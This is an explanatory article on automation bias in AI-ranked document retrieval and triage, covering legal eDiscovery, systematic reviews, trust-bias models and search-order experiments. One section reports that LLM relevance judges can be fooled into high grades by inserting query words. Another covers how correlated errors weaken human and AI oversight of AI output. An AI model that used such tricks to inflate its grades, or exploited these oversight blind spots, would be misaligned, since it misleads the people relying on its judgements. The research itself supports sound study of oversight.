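# Automation bias in AI-ranked document retrieval and information triage

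## What AI-ranked review is and what automation bias means

AI-ranked review helps people search collections that contain more documents than they have time to read. Software ranks the documents by their predicted relevance to a question, and people read from the top. Lawyers use it to find emails they must hand over to an opponent, and medical researchers use it to find trials to include in evidence reviews. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, or to rely on it instead of checking the evidence. Ranked review is clearly open to this bias because a document's place in the list shows reviewers how the software scored it before they read it.

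A ranker is the software that orders the documents, whether it is a search engine, a trained classifier or a language model. It gives each document a relevance score, which sets the document's place in the list. Only some tools show reviewers this score. In prioritised review, reviewers read the documents in the ranker's order, most promising first.

### From query to decision

A case study by the law firm Redgrave LLP illustrates the whole process. It used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry, and *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed the data. The task, a common one in American litigation, was to find every document that responds to a written request. A machine-learning ranker from the company Relativity ordered the documents, and junior contract lawyers read down the list, marking each one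 responsive or not. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, an account in the legal trade press, reports that the team had 24 people. They stopped after 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the way down. This stopping point is the cutoff, and in most reviews nobody reads the documents below it.

In this case the lawyers later read the remaining 10,595 documents too, and a subject-matter expert independently judged a random sample of 1,000 from the whole collection. The expert found 73 responsive documents in the sample. The ranker had placed about 71 of these above the cutoff for human review, but the lawyers marked only 47 of them responsive, so almost all the missed documents were missed after a person had opened them.

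Cormack and Grossman attribute the gap to disagreement over what "responsive" means. The lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers accepted. Their explanation is plausible, but no second team read the same documents in random order, so we cannot tell from the data how much the order itself affected the lawyers' decisions.

### How rankers produce the order

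The oldest method still in wide use counts words. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*, give the standard formula, BM25, which adds up a contribution from every query word that occurs in the document:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t} \text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t + k_1\left(1-b+b\cdot\frac{\text{length}}{\text{average length}}\right)}$$

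Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and *k*₁ and *b* are tuning constants. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is higher for rarer words. In a collection of 45,004 documents, it is about 6.9 for a word that occurs in 45 of them and about 2.2 for a word that occurs in 4,500. The fraction makes each further occurrence of a word add less to the score. In a document of average length, with *k*₁ at 1.2, ten occurrences add only about twice as much as one. BM25 doesn't take meaning into account, so the word "dismissal" adds nothing to a document's score for a query about "firing".

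Embeddings deal with that problem. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the relevance score measures how close the document's list is to the query's. Comparing the lists is quick, but the model processes the two texts separately and can miss how they relate. Large systems therefore work in two stages, which *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes. The embedding model first fetches a batch of candidates, say fifty. A slower model called a reranker then processes the query together with each candidate and reorders the batch. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) lists current examples of both types, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Rank1-32B, a reranker that writes out a chain of reasoning before outputting a relevance judgement. The first stage is itself a cutoff, because a document it fails to fetch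 never reaches the reranker or a person.

A third kind of ranker learns from the reviewers. In continuous active learning each human decision helps to retrain the ranker, which then chooses the next documents. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, set out a version that needs only one relevant document to start:

1. Add 100 random documents to the relevant one and provisionally label them all "not relevant". (Where relevant documents are rare, nearly all these labels will be right.)
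2. Train a classifier on this set, then take the random documents out again.
3. Give the reviewer the highest-scoring unread document.
4. Add the reviewer's decision to the training set and repeat, with batches that grow by about a tenth each round, until the reviewer has found enough.

The reviewer's judgements, including any mistaken ones, shape the ranked list that the reviewer reads next.

Language models can score documents without any training examples. Jaumann, Wiedholz and Friedrich (2025), in *LGAR*, gave a model the written inclusion and exclusion criteria of a systematic review and asked it to grade each abstract on a numerical scale. Many abstracts received the same grade, so a second, smaller model ordered the abstracts within each grade. Across 26 past reviews, using the open model Llama 3.3, the top tenth of the list contained an average of 72% of the relevant papers, compared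 with 40% for BM25. Jaumann and colleagues prefer a ranked list to a yes-or-no answer from the model because the user can choose the cutoff. The user must also work out how much a middling rank means.

### Recall, precision and prevalence

Suppose a search returns 1,000 abstracts, of which 40 are relevant. A ranker orders the abstracts, and a reviewer reads the top 200, which contain 36 of the 40. The reviewer marks 45 abstracts as relevant, 30 of them correctly.

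Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review finds. Here it found 30 of 40, or 75%. Of the ten it missed, four were below the cutoff, and the reviewer saw the other six but did not mark them relevant. Precision is the share of documents marked relevant that are relevant, which here is 30 of 45, or 67%. Prevalence is the share of relevant documents in the set a reviewer is reading. It is 4% in the whole collection, 18% in the top 200 and 0.5% in the 800 below, so prioritised review at least changes the mix of documents a person reads.

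Reviewers can get a rough sense of precision by rechecking the documents marked relevant, but recall also depends on relevant documents that nobody has found. Cormack and Grossman's 2015 paper recounts the best-known demonstration of this problem, by the researchers Blair and Maron. Lawyers and paralegals ran keyword searches for 51 information requests and continued until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. About 80% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so they would have seen no sign in those documents that they had missed most of the relevant ones.

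### Where the order matters

Early arguments about cutoffs arose in legal disclosure. *Technology-Assisted Review* (Burns and Morton, 2014) describes the first published American court opinion on the subject, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case involving about three million emails. The defendant's software scored documents from 100 down to zero, and the defendant proposed to review only the top 40,000, at five dollars each. That would have left almost 99% of the emails unread. The judge, Andrew Peck, refused to set the cutoff in advance because it would depend on what the statistics showed about the documents left behind. The protocol he later approved included an elusion sample, in which lawyers would read a random sample of the documents the software had set aside (2,399 in this case) to check for anything important.

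Researchers also use AI ranking in systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a question. They search broadly and discard most of the records they find. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) cites an analysis of 195 reviews whose searches returned between 27 and 92,020 records, with an average yield of 2.94%. Researchers rate the ranking tools by "work saved over sampling", which is how much less they have to read to find 95% of the relevant records than if they read in random order. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews, reports savings of roughly 49% to 87% on benchmarks, which means that 95% of the relevant studies were in the first 8% to 46% of the list. The guidelines also call for an explicit stopping rule and a record of every human override.

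Triage means sorting incoming items, such as safety reports, security alerts and job applications, by urgency or promise to decide which get human attention, and how soon. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audits a tool that a Dutch platform for academic vacancies uses to order CVs, while the hiring committee makes every decision. On 300 synthetic CVs, finding 95% of the relevant candidates meant reading 49% of the CVs in the tool's order, compared with 95% in an arbitrary order and 47.5% in a perfect one.

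The audit also found that the language model that wrote the synthetic CVs had made the stronger candidates' documents longer, so sorting by character count alone put every top-tier CV first. A committee could not have seen this from the scores. On new CVs of similar length, the tool still ranked them nearly as well as a perfect ordering would, but a ranker can be right for reasons that don't hold for the next set of documents. The tool shows a score for each CV and asks reviewers for a second look when their label conflicts strongly with it. This prompt might catch careless mistakes, or it might lead reviewers to abandon sound judgements. The audit could not show which, because its test runs used preset labels instead of human reviewers.

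### Automation bias

Concern about such effects began in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA, studied what happens when flight crews rely on automated cues instead of watching the instruments. They distinguished commission errors, in which a person accepts something because the machine wrongly recommended it, from omission errors, in which a person misses something because the machine failed to point it out.

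*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that separates the two. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events on their gauges and map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew the aid was imperfect and the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid was right on 88 events, failed to announce six and was wrong on six.

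| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88): correct responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent (6): events missed | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Aid wrong (6): wrong directives followed | 3.92 | no directives |
| All 100: correct responses | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid made people better overall but much worse on the events it missed. The students underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, yet they followed it even when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate. Those who felt that the aid let them hand off responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The errors seem to have come more from what the students stopped checking than from an exaggerated opinion of the aid.

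In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that automation bias overlaps with complacency, the habit of monitoring a reliable system too little, and that attention is central to both. They found the bias in experts and novices, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

In ranked review, a commission error is marking a document relevant because it ranked near the top. An omission error is passing over a relevant document because it ranked low, or assuming that nothing of value lies below the cutoff. A team that stops reading after an elusion sample finds no relevant documents is not making that assumption, because it has checked the evidence and accepted the risk of missing some.

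The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, gives no general rate for automation bias with current AI. It says that the bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for the result. It cites evidence from medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions, and says that evidence from work with generative AI has accumulated since early 2025. In one randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people checked annotations that carried an AI label. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort, and also when they held a more favourable view of AI. The effort finding matters for document review, where disagreeing with the ranker often means reading the whole document. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to make the overseers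 of high-risk systems aware of automation bias.

### Three neighbours

Position bias is the tendency of items high in a list to get more attention and be chosen more often, regardless of merit. Even an alphabetical list produces it. It can be hard to distinguish from automation bias. For example, a reviewer might stop at document 200 at the end of the day and miss a relevant one at 640. The log of opened documents would look the same whichever bias caused the miss. If the reviewer would also have stopped at 200 in an alphabetical list, position alone explains the miss. If the reviewer stopped because they believed nothing ranked so low could matter, and the ranker's record does not support that belief, it is automation bias.

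Trust bias, a term from an eye-tracking study of web searchers, is the part of position bias that remains among items a person has looked at, where the person thinks one item is better because it is ranked higher. This is very close to automation bias. A searcher who reads two equally good summaries and clicks the first is hard to classify, because the ranker may have used the full text of both pages. If it did, its order carries information that the summaries lack, and the click is sensible. The click shows automation bias only if the searcher relies on the order more than the ranker's accuracy justifies, and this can't be determined from the click alone.

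Anchoring shifts a judgement toward a value seen earlier, whatever its source. Suppose a reviewer would correctly rate a document's relevance at 50, but rates it 70 after seeing an AI score of 80. The reviewer has given the machine's output too much weight, which is automation bias by definition. But a score of 80 from a colleague might have had the same effect. Only an experiment that varies the stated source of the score can show whether it influences reviewers more when they think it came from a machine.

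### When following the ranker is reasonable

A reviewer who has ten seconds per abstract and a ranker that is nearly always right does well to follow the ranker. Researchers disagree about what to call this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) classifies accepting everything from an accurate system as mere compliance, even though it may improve performance, and says appropriate reliance requires people to tell the system's correct advice from its incorrect advice. That is a fair standard for skill, but it is too strict a test for bias when someone has no other information. Document reviewers nearly always have other information, because the text is in front of them. They show automation bias when they let the rank override the text, or when they don't read the text despite having time to.

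High agreement between reviewer and ranker therefore proves little. Neither does a rise in overall accuracy, which some studies of AI advice use as their only measure, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Skitka's totals alone would have shown only a benefit. A study has to compare decisions made with and without the ranking, separately for items the ranker gets right and items it gets wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a common scheme in which people decide, see the machine's advice, then decide again. The results should include both over-reliance, where someone abandons a correct answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance, where someone keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of whether people catch AI errors must also measure whether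 they leave correct output alone, since a reviewer who overruled everything would catch every error.

This scheme doesn't fit ranked lists well. Reviewers see the documents in ranked order from the start, so researchers can't record a first decision made without the ranking's influence. They need a second group that reads the same documents in shuffled order. A ranker also doesn't give verdicts that could be plainly wrong, so experimenters have to create errors by placing irrelevant documents near the top and relevant ones near the bottom.

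Someone must also judge which documents are relevant, and people who have never seen the ranking will still disagree. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both judges accept divided by the number that at least one accepts. In the studies they collect, the overlap between professional reviewers ranges from 0.16 to 0.35. For one archivist who judged the same documents twice, the overlap between the two rounds was only 0.60 to 0.81. An experiment can tolerate that much disagreement if both groups are scored against the same answer key and review enough documents. Field data don't allow this comparison because every reviewer saw the ranking.

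## How a ranking can change a reviewer's judgement: theory and a worked example

A reviewer can miss a relevant document by never reading it, or by reading it and rejecting it. The order of the list can contribute to either mistake. Web search researchers have built models that separate attention from judgement, and these models apply to document review with little change.

### Attention and trust

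The examination model assumes that people click a search result only if they look at it and judge it relevant. The probability of a click on a document at rank *k* is then

$$P(\text{click}) = \theta_k\,\gamma$$

Here θₖ is the probability that a person looks at the result at rank *k*, and γ is the probability that the document is relevant to the query. Suppose people look at 90% of first results and 30% of eighth results. A document with a γ of 0.5 gets a click 45% of the time at rank 1 and 15% of the time at rank 8. The model assumes that anyone who looks at a document judges it correctly, so position bias comes entirely from differences in attention.

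The examination model leaves out trust bias, which affects how people judge items they have already looked at. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, added this effect to the model:

$$P(\text{click at rank } k) = \theta_k\left[\varepsilon^{+}_k\,\gamma + \varepsilon^{-}_k\,(1-\gamma)\right]$$

After looking at the document at rank k, a person clicks it with probability ε⁺ₖ if it is relevant and ε⁻ₖ if it is irrelevant. The model represents trust by letting both probabilities vary with rank. Setting ε⁺ to 1 and ε⁻ to 0 at every rank gives the examination model again. For document review, "click" becomes "mark relevant", "look at" becomes "read", and θ drops to zero at the cutoff.

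These probabilities are hard to measure because a click log records neither what people looked at nor what was relevant. Shuffling the results, a common way to measure attention, gives only one average click rate for each rank, which isn't enough to separate three unknowns. Agarwal and colleagues instead used expectation-maximisation, which starts from guesses, calculates how likely it is that each logged result was looked at and relevant, updates the guesses to match, and repeats until they barely change. A separate classifier estimated relevance from features of the query and document.

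They applied this to two weeks of searches in Gmail and Google Drive, using the top five positions. ε⁺ was nearly the same at every rank, so people who looked at a relevant item usually clicked it wherever it was. ε⁻ was much higher at the top, so most of the mistakes were clicks on irrelevant items that ranked high. In automation bias terms, this is evidence of commission errors, with little sign of omission errors among items people had seen. But these people were searching their own email and files, where they may well recognise the right item at a glance, and a reviewer reading a stranger's emails doesn't have that familiarity.

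### A worked example

Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents, of which 500 are relevant. The ranker puts 400 of the relevant ones in the top 1,000. An unaided reviewer, who reads everything in shuffled order, marks as relevant 80% of the relevant documents (the hit rate) and 10% of the irrelevant ones (the false-alarm rate).

Now the same reviewer reads everything in ranked order. In the top 1,000, the reviewer expects relevant documents and marks them relevant more readily, with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. Further down, the reviewer expects few relevant documents, and the rates fall to 50% and 2%. All these rates are assumptions chosen to illustrate the effect.

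| Documents | Hits, shuffled | Hits, ranked | False alarms, shuffled | False alarms, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 (400 relevant) | 320 | 380 | 60 | 180 |
| Other 9,000 (100 relevant) | 80 | 50 | 890 | 178 |
| All 10,000 (500 relevant) | 400 | 430 | 950 | 358 |

The ranking improves the usual measures, raising recall from 80% to 86% and precision from 30% to 55%. But the reviewer now finds only 50 of the 100 relevant documents that the ranker placed too low, down from 80 without the ranking. The team most needed a human reader for these documents, because the ranker had already missed them. A team that reads all 9,000 lower-ranked documents to guard against the ranker's mistakes therefore gets much less protection than the reviewer's unaided hit rate suggests.

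### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory can show whether the reviewer has become better at telling documents apart or has only changed how much evidence to demand. It assumes that each document gives the reviewer an impression of relevance, which varies from document to document. For relevant and irrelevant documents the impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures the ability to discriminate. The criterion, *c*, is the strength of impression above which the reviewer marks a document relevant. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate,

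$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. For example, *z* of 80% is 0.84 and *z* of 10% is −1.28, which gives the unaided reviewer a d′ of 2.12.

| | d′ | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Ranked order, top 1,000 | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| Ranked order, other 9,000 | 2.05 | 1.03 |

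The reviewer's ability to discriminate hardly changes, while the criterion moves a long way in both directions. The totals hide this shift. An analyst who pooled all 10,000 decisions would calculate a d′ of 2.86 for ranked order and wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become much better at judging documents. The extra discrimination comes from the ranker, which sorted the documents before the reviewer saw them.

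The Gmail and Drive estimates don't fit this pattern neatly. A pure criterion shift should raise both ε⁺ and ε⁻ at the top of the list, but Agarwal and colleagues found that ε⁺ was almost flat. It may have been too close to 100% to rise much. Their published values can't show whether it was, because they are relative to ε⁺ at the first position.

### When leaning on the rank is rational

A change of criterion is not a mistake in itself. Bayes' rule gives the weight that a document's rank deserves:

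$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{rank}\mid\text{relevant})}{P(\text{rank}\mid\text{irrelevant})} \times \frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{relevant, rank})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{irrelevant, rank})}$$

In the example, the odds that a random document is relevant are 1 to 19. The top 1,000 contain 80% of the relevant documents and 6.3% of the irrelevant ones, so ranking in the top 1,000 multiplies the odds by 12.7, giving 2 to 3. Ranking lower multiplies them by 0.21, giving 1 to 89. A sensible reviewer should need more convincing text to judge a document relevant when its odds start at 1 to 89.

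How far a reviewer should shift their criterion in response to the ranking depends on how bad each kind of error is. The unaided reviewer's criterion is best if missing a relevant document is about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. A perfectly calibrated reviewer with the same d′ who weighed the errors this way would mark 98% of relevant documents and 47% of irrelevant ones in the top 1,000, and 55% and 2% below it. The reviewer in the example comes close to this below the top 1,000, marking 50% and 2%. The 30 lost documents therefore result mostly from a reasonable policy, and the example as it stands shows little automation bias.

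Suppose a weaker ranker puts only 200 of the 500 relevant documents in the top 1,000, and the reviewer behaves as before. Total hits drop to 340, 60 fewer than in shuffled order. Before the reviewer reads a lower-ranked document, the odds that it is relevant are now 1 to 29, and a calibrated reviewer would accept about 74% of the relevant documents there. Accepting only 50% gives the rank more weight than its accuracy justifies, which is automation bias. The reviewer may be unable to tell the two rankers apart, because their lists look the same on the screen. Behaviour that suits a good ranker can also become a mistake when the next case brings new documents.

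The right criterion also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A lawyer looking for one decisive email, or a researcher who needs every trial of a rare side effect, may consider a miss far more than 12 times as bad. For them, the strict criterion further down the list would be wrong even with the better ranker.

A reviewer can also count the same evidence twice. The last term in Bayes' rule measures what the text adds once the rank is known. Suppose a keyword appears in 80% of relevant documents and 20% of irrelevant ones, and the ranker puts a document high only because it contains that word. Finding the keyword should multiply the odds of relevance by four, from 1:19 to 4:19, which is a probability of 17%. A reviewer who treats the high rank and the keyword as separate pieces of evidence multiplies by four twice and gets 46%. The rank is additional evidence only where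 the ranker used information that the reviewer lacks.

The double counting can also happen later, when someone else relies on the reviewer's decision. For example, a supervising lawyer might see that a document is in the top 1,000 and that the reviewer marked it relevant. If the reviewer had read it without knowing its rank, the mark would multiply the odds of relevance by eight (80% divided by 10%), giving an 84% chance that the document is relevant. But the reviewer more readily marked high-ranked documents relevant, so the mark multiplies the odds by only 3.2, and the chance is 68%. A supervisor who assumes 84% counts the rank twice, once directly and once through the reviewer's mark.

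### When ranker and reviewer make the same mistakes

The example assumes that an unaided reviewer finds 80% of the relevant documents even among those the ranker scored too low. That is optimistic because some documents, such as an email in unusual slang, might be hard for both the ranker and the reviewer. The reviewer would then catch fewer of the ranker's errors, even without seeing the ranking.

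Simple bounds show how much this could matter. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which studies AI systems that check other AI systems, uses the rule that two checkers can't share more errors than the better one makes. Their shared error rate also can't be lower than the product of their individual rates, unless one tends to do well where the other does badly. In the example, the ranker places 20% of relevant documents too low and the unaided reviewer misses 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same 4% of relevant documents, or 20 of the 500. If their errors coincide completely, both will miss the same 100.

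The best recent measurement of how far people and models make the same errors is in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human answers to 3,957 questions on matters such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe plans, and compared the majority answer of three people with the answers of two language models. Errors by people and models had a correlation of 0.41, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. With that correlation, the ranker and the unaided reviewer in the example would miss about 53 of the same relevant documents. That is roughly as many as the reviewer missed by reading in ranked order, even though the unaided reviewer never sees the ranking. The comparison is only a rough guide, since judging relevance is a different task and Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models often get wrong.

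*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence that lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI. A second reader can still help in such cases, but less than the two separate error rates would suggest. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, which limits the gain from even a perfect way of combining their answers. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the share was 12.7% for one of the models.

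Seeing the machine's output can make people's errors overlap more with the machine's. In that study, groups working without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that one model got wrong, compared with 20.6% for groups who first saw candidate answers from that model. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

A second language model would probably be a less independent check than a person. Shi and colleagues tested two models whose errors had a correlation of 0.60. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) combined nine language-model judges and found that the panel was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes because the judges' errors overlapped. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)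 found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

### How language models misjudge relevance

Language models now rank documents and sometimes replace human assessors, so researchers have compared their relevance judgements with people's. In several experiments, the models labelled too many documents relevant. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, gave nine models passages that professional assessors had already judged. The assessors had marked 33% of them relevant. Llama 3 70B marked 59% to 67% relevant, depending on the wording of the instructions, while GPT-4o came much closer, at 32% to 41%. Among the better models, "not relevant" labels were right 82% to 98% of the time, but "relevant" labels only 39% to 69%. A ranker built on a model that labels too many documents relevant would tend to put irrelevant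 ones near the top, where the Gmail and Drive data suggest that people are most likely to accept them.

The presence of query words partly explains the generous grades. Alaofi and colleagues assembled passages of 100 random words and inserted the query at a random point. With the simplest instructions, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages the highest possible grade. GPT-4o made this mistake much less often. They cite other research showing that matching words also sway people. A ranker and a reader could therefore make the same error in practice. The ranker could promote an irrelevant passage because it contains the query terms, and a tired reader skimming for those terms could stop at it.

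In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models grade passages by their meaning or their words. They added a single sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. When the sentence was just the query, Gemma, one of four small open models they tested, gave most of the passages the top grade. When the sentence answered the query without using any of its words, the models rarely gave the top grade. A model that depends on query words can therefore overrate a page that repeats the question and underrate one that answers it in other words.

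The same models gave a higher grade than the human assessors for 45% to 67% of passages and a lower one for 5% to 12%. Their confidence did not help identify errors. Qwen's average confidence was 97.7% when it correctly called a passage relevant and 97.6% when it wrongly did so. A relevance score shown to a reviewer could therefore look equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When the researchers asked the models which of two passages was better and then swapped the order of the passages, the models changed their answer for 24% to 45% of pairs. On the remaining pairs, they were right 85% to 93% of the time.

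Not all LLMs are generous when judging relevance. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, tested models on full Wikipedia articles instead of short passages. On one set of queries, a small Llama model accepted 90% of relevant articles but also 70% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highly. GPT-4o-mini was much stricter, accepting 57% and 19% respectively. In signal detection terms, Llama's d′ is about 0.8 and GPT-4o-mini's is 1.0, while their criteria are −0.9 and 0.3, so the models differ more in strictness than in ability to discriminate. Saha and colleagues also found only a weak link between shared query words and Llama's scores for irrelevant articles, so keywords can't account for all its errors. The models struggled to pick out the useful part of a long article when only a little of it was relevant, as is common in legal and medical documents.

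Instructions can also change how strict a model is. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) told six models to judge as different kinds of assessor, such as a subject expert or a checker of evidence. The role mostly changed how much evidence the models required, much like a criterion shift in a person, and rarely reversed their judgements.

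A model that grades several documents in one batch can also be influenced by their order. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, had models grade the same moderately relevant documents after either excellent or irrelevant ones. For a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4o gave them an average grade of 0.88 out of 3 after four excellent documents and 1.74 after four irrelevant ones. The correct grade was 2. This effect, called threshold priming, also occurs in human assessors. It appeared in most of the tests. However, in the longest batches Llama 2 70B tended to give higher grades after excellent documents than after irrelevant ones, and on a query about mechanical ventilation no model showed the effect in the shortest batches.

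Grading each document separately removes this influence. For documents graded in batches, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried telling models to imitate people with particular personalities. Telling them to be very agreeable reduced priming in all eight set-ups for two Llama 3 models and in none for GPT-3.5. They didn't measure whether the resulting grades were more accurate.

Newer models have replaced most of the models tested in these experiments. GPT-4o's resistance to planted words suggests that some weaknesses shrink as models improve. But greater accuracy would not make the remaining errors independent, given the evidence that more capable models make more similar errors.

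### How biased decisions retrain the ranker

In continuous active learning, every decision becomes a training label for the ranker, so biased decisions can affect what reviewers see next. Many search engines learn from clicks in a similar way. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* explains that training directly on clicks gives poor results because position strongly affects which items people click. The standard correction divides each click by θ, which gives more weight to clicks at ranks where people rarely look.

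This corrects for attention but leaves trust bias in place. Dividing the trust-bias formula by θ and rearranging gives

$$\varepsilon^{-}_k + (\varepsilon^{+}_k - \varepsilon^{-}_k)\,\gamma$$

For a completely irrelevant document γ is zero, so only the false-alarm rate ε⁻ remains. In the worked example ε⁻ is 0.30 near the top and 0.02 further down, so even after the correction an irrelevant document looks 15 times as relevant near the top as it does further down. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proposes subtracting the false clicks expected at each rank before rescaling. This requires estimates of only the products θε⁺ and θε⁻, so the software doesn't need to estimate attention and trust separately. In prioritised review the standard correction changes nothing for the documents people have read, because θ is already 1 for each of them.

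In the worked example, the reviewer working in ranked order labels 788 documents "relevant", and 430 of those labels are correct. Of the correct labels, 88% are for documents in the top 1,000, although only 80% of the relevant documents are there. The reviewer labels half of the relevant documents that the ranker placed too low "not relevant", so retraining on these labels reinforces those ranking errors. It also reinforces the ranker's errors on the 180 irrelevant documents in the top 1,000 that the reviewer labels "relevant". Retraining need not make the ranker worse overall, because a larger share of the "relevant" labels are correct than when the documents are reviewed in shuffled order. But the ranker could become steadily better at finding familiar kinds of relevant document while remaining poor at finding unusual ones.

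Documents below the cutoff create a further problem because nobody labels them. Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) treat this as selection bias and adapt a statistical method from economics to account for relevant documents that the system never showed to users.

In ordinary search, the damage from trust bias may be small. Agarwal and colleagues trained an email search ranker to correct for trust as well as attention and tested it on about 100 million live queries for each version. Clicks rose by 0.33% compared with a ranker corrected for attention alone. Email users choose from a handful of results and can search again if they don't find what they want. A reviewer's mistaken rejection may never be checked, and every later batch depends on it.

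Language models can extend the loop beyond a single review. Chen and colleagues, who studied personality instructions, warn that biased relevance labels from models could enter the training data of later models and reinforce the original bias. Yu and colleagues describe a related circularity. When language models both rank the documents and grade the results, a measured improvement may reflect only the models' shared preferences. An elusion sample can reveal what the ranker has missed, as long as its reviewers don't judge the documents more strictly because they know where they came from.

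## Experiments that change only the order of search results

The first result on an ordinary search page is usually the best, so people might click it because of its position or its quality. Researchers can separate these effects by showing different people the same results in different orders. Some have recorded which results people choose, and others have measured what people believe after reading them.

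### What people choose

Trust bias got its name from an eye-tracking study, *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005). Students at Cornell University answered ten questions using Google, writing their own queries. Half the questions asked for a particular page, such as a map of Greyhound bus routes, and half for a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. Software between the students and Google left the results alone, swapped the top two, or reversed the whole page, usually ten results. No student suspected this. Of the 22 people in this phase, 16 produced usable eye-tracking data. Six of them saw the normal order, five the swapped order and five the reversed order. Separate judges ranked the result summaries by how promising they looked.

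The main test compared the top two results. This table counts the searches in which a student clicked exactly one of them.

| Summary the judges preferred | Normal order: clicks on first, second | Swapped order: clicks on first, second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19, 1 | 15, 1 |
| Second | 5, 2 | 10, 7 |
| No preference | 9, 1 | 11, 3 |

In the normal order, the first result received 19 of the 20 clicks when the judges preferred it, while the second received only two of the seven clicks when they preferred that one. If position had no influence, the preferred result would have received about the same share in both cases. The swapped order produced a similar but weaker pattern.

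The bottom row bears most directly on trust. In the swapped order, Google had originally ranked the second result above the first, so any information Google used that the summaries didn't show would have favoured the second. Students still chose the first result 11 times out of 14. They didn't know about the swap, and following Google may have been a good habit in general, but in these searches it misled them.

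Much of the normal-order result depends on only seven clicks by at most six students, and the significance test treated every click as independent although each student could contribute several. The students also did not always compare the two results. In an earlier phase with unaltered pages, they looked at the second summary before only 57% of their clicks on the first result. Some of the preference for the first result therefore comes from not looking further, which is position bias but not trust bias.

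Reversing the order of the results had a clearer effect. The average position of a clicked result went from 2.66 to 4.03. On a page of ten, the average would have risen to 8.34 if students had found and clicked the same results as before, and stayed at 2.66 if they had clicked purely by position. The actual increase was only about a quarter of that difference. Students also looked at more summaries and clicked less often, at 0.64 clicks per query instead of 0.80. The results they chose were less relevant. Among clicks on the top five positions, the chosen result ranked 3.27 on average in the judges' order, compared with 2.67 on the other pages. This resembles threshold priming, in which people grade a middling document higher after seeing irrelevant ones.

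*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reports that students in the same experiment examined the badly ranked lists more closely but still succeeded less often. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found much the same when they moved only the result that people needed. When that result was low on the page, people searched for longer and found it less often, especially when they were looking for a fact.

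### Trust, or good enough?

*Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* (Keane, O'Brien and Smyth, 2008) reports a somewhat larger test at University College Dublin. Thirty science students answered 16 questions about computing, such as "Who invented Java?", on a copy of Google that returned stored results. All of them thought it was the real Google. The copy showed some lists in Google's order and others in reverse, and the researchers recorded the first click on each list.

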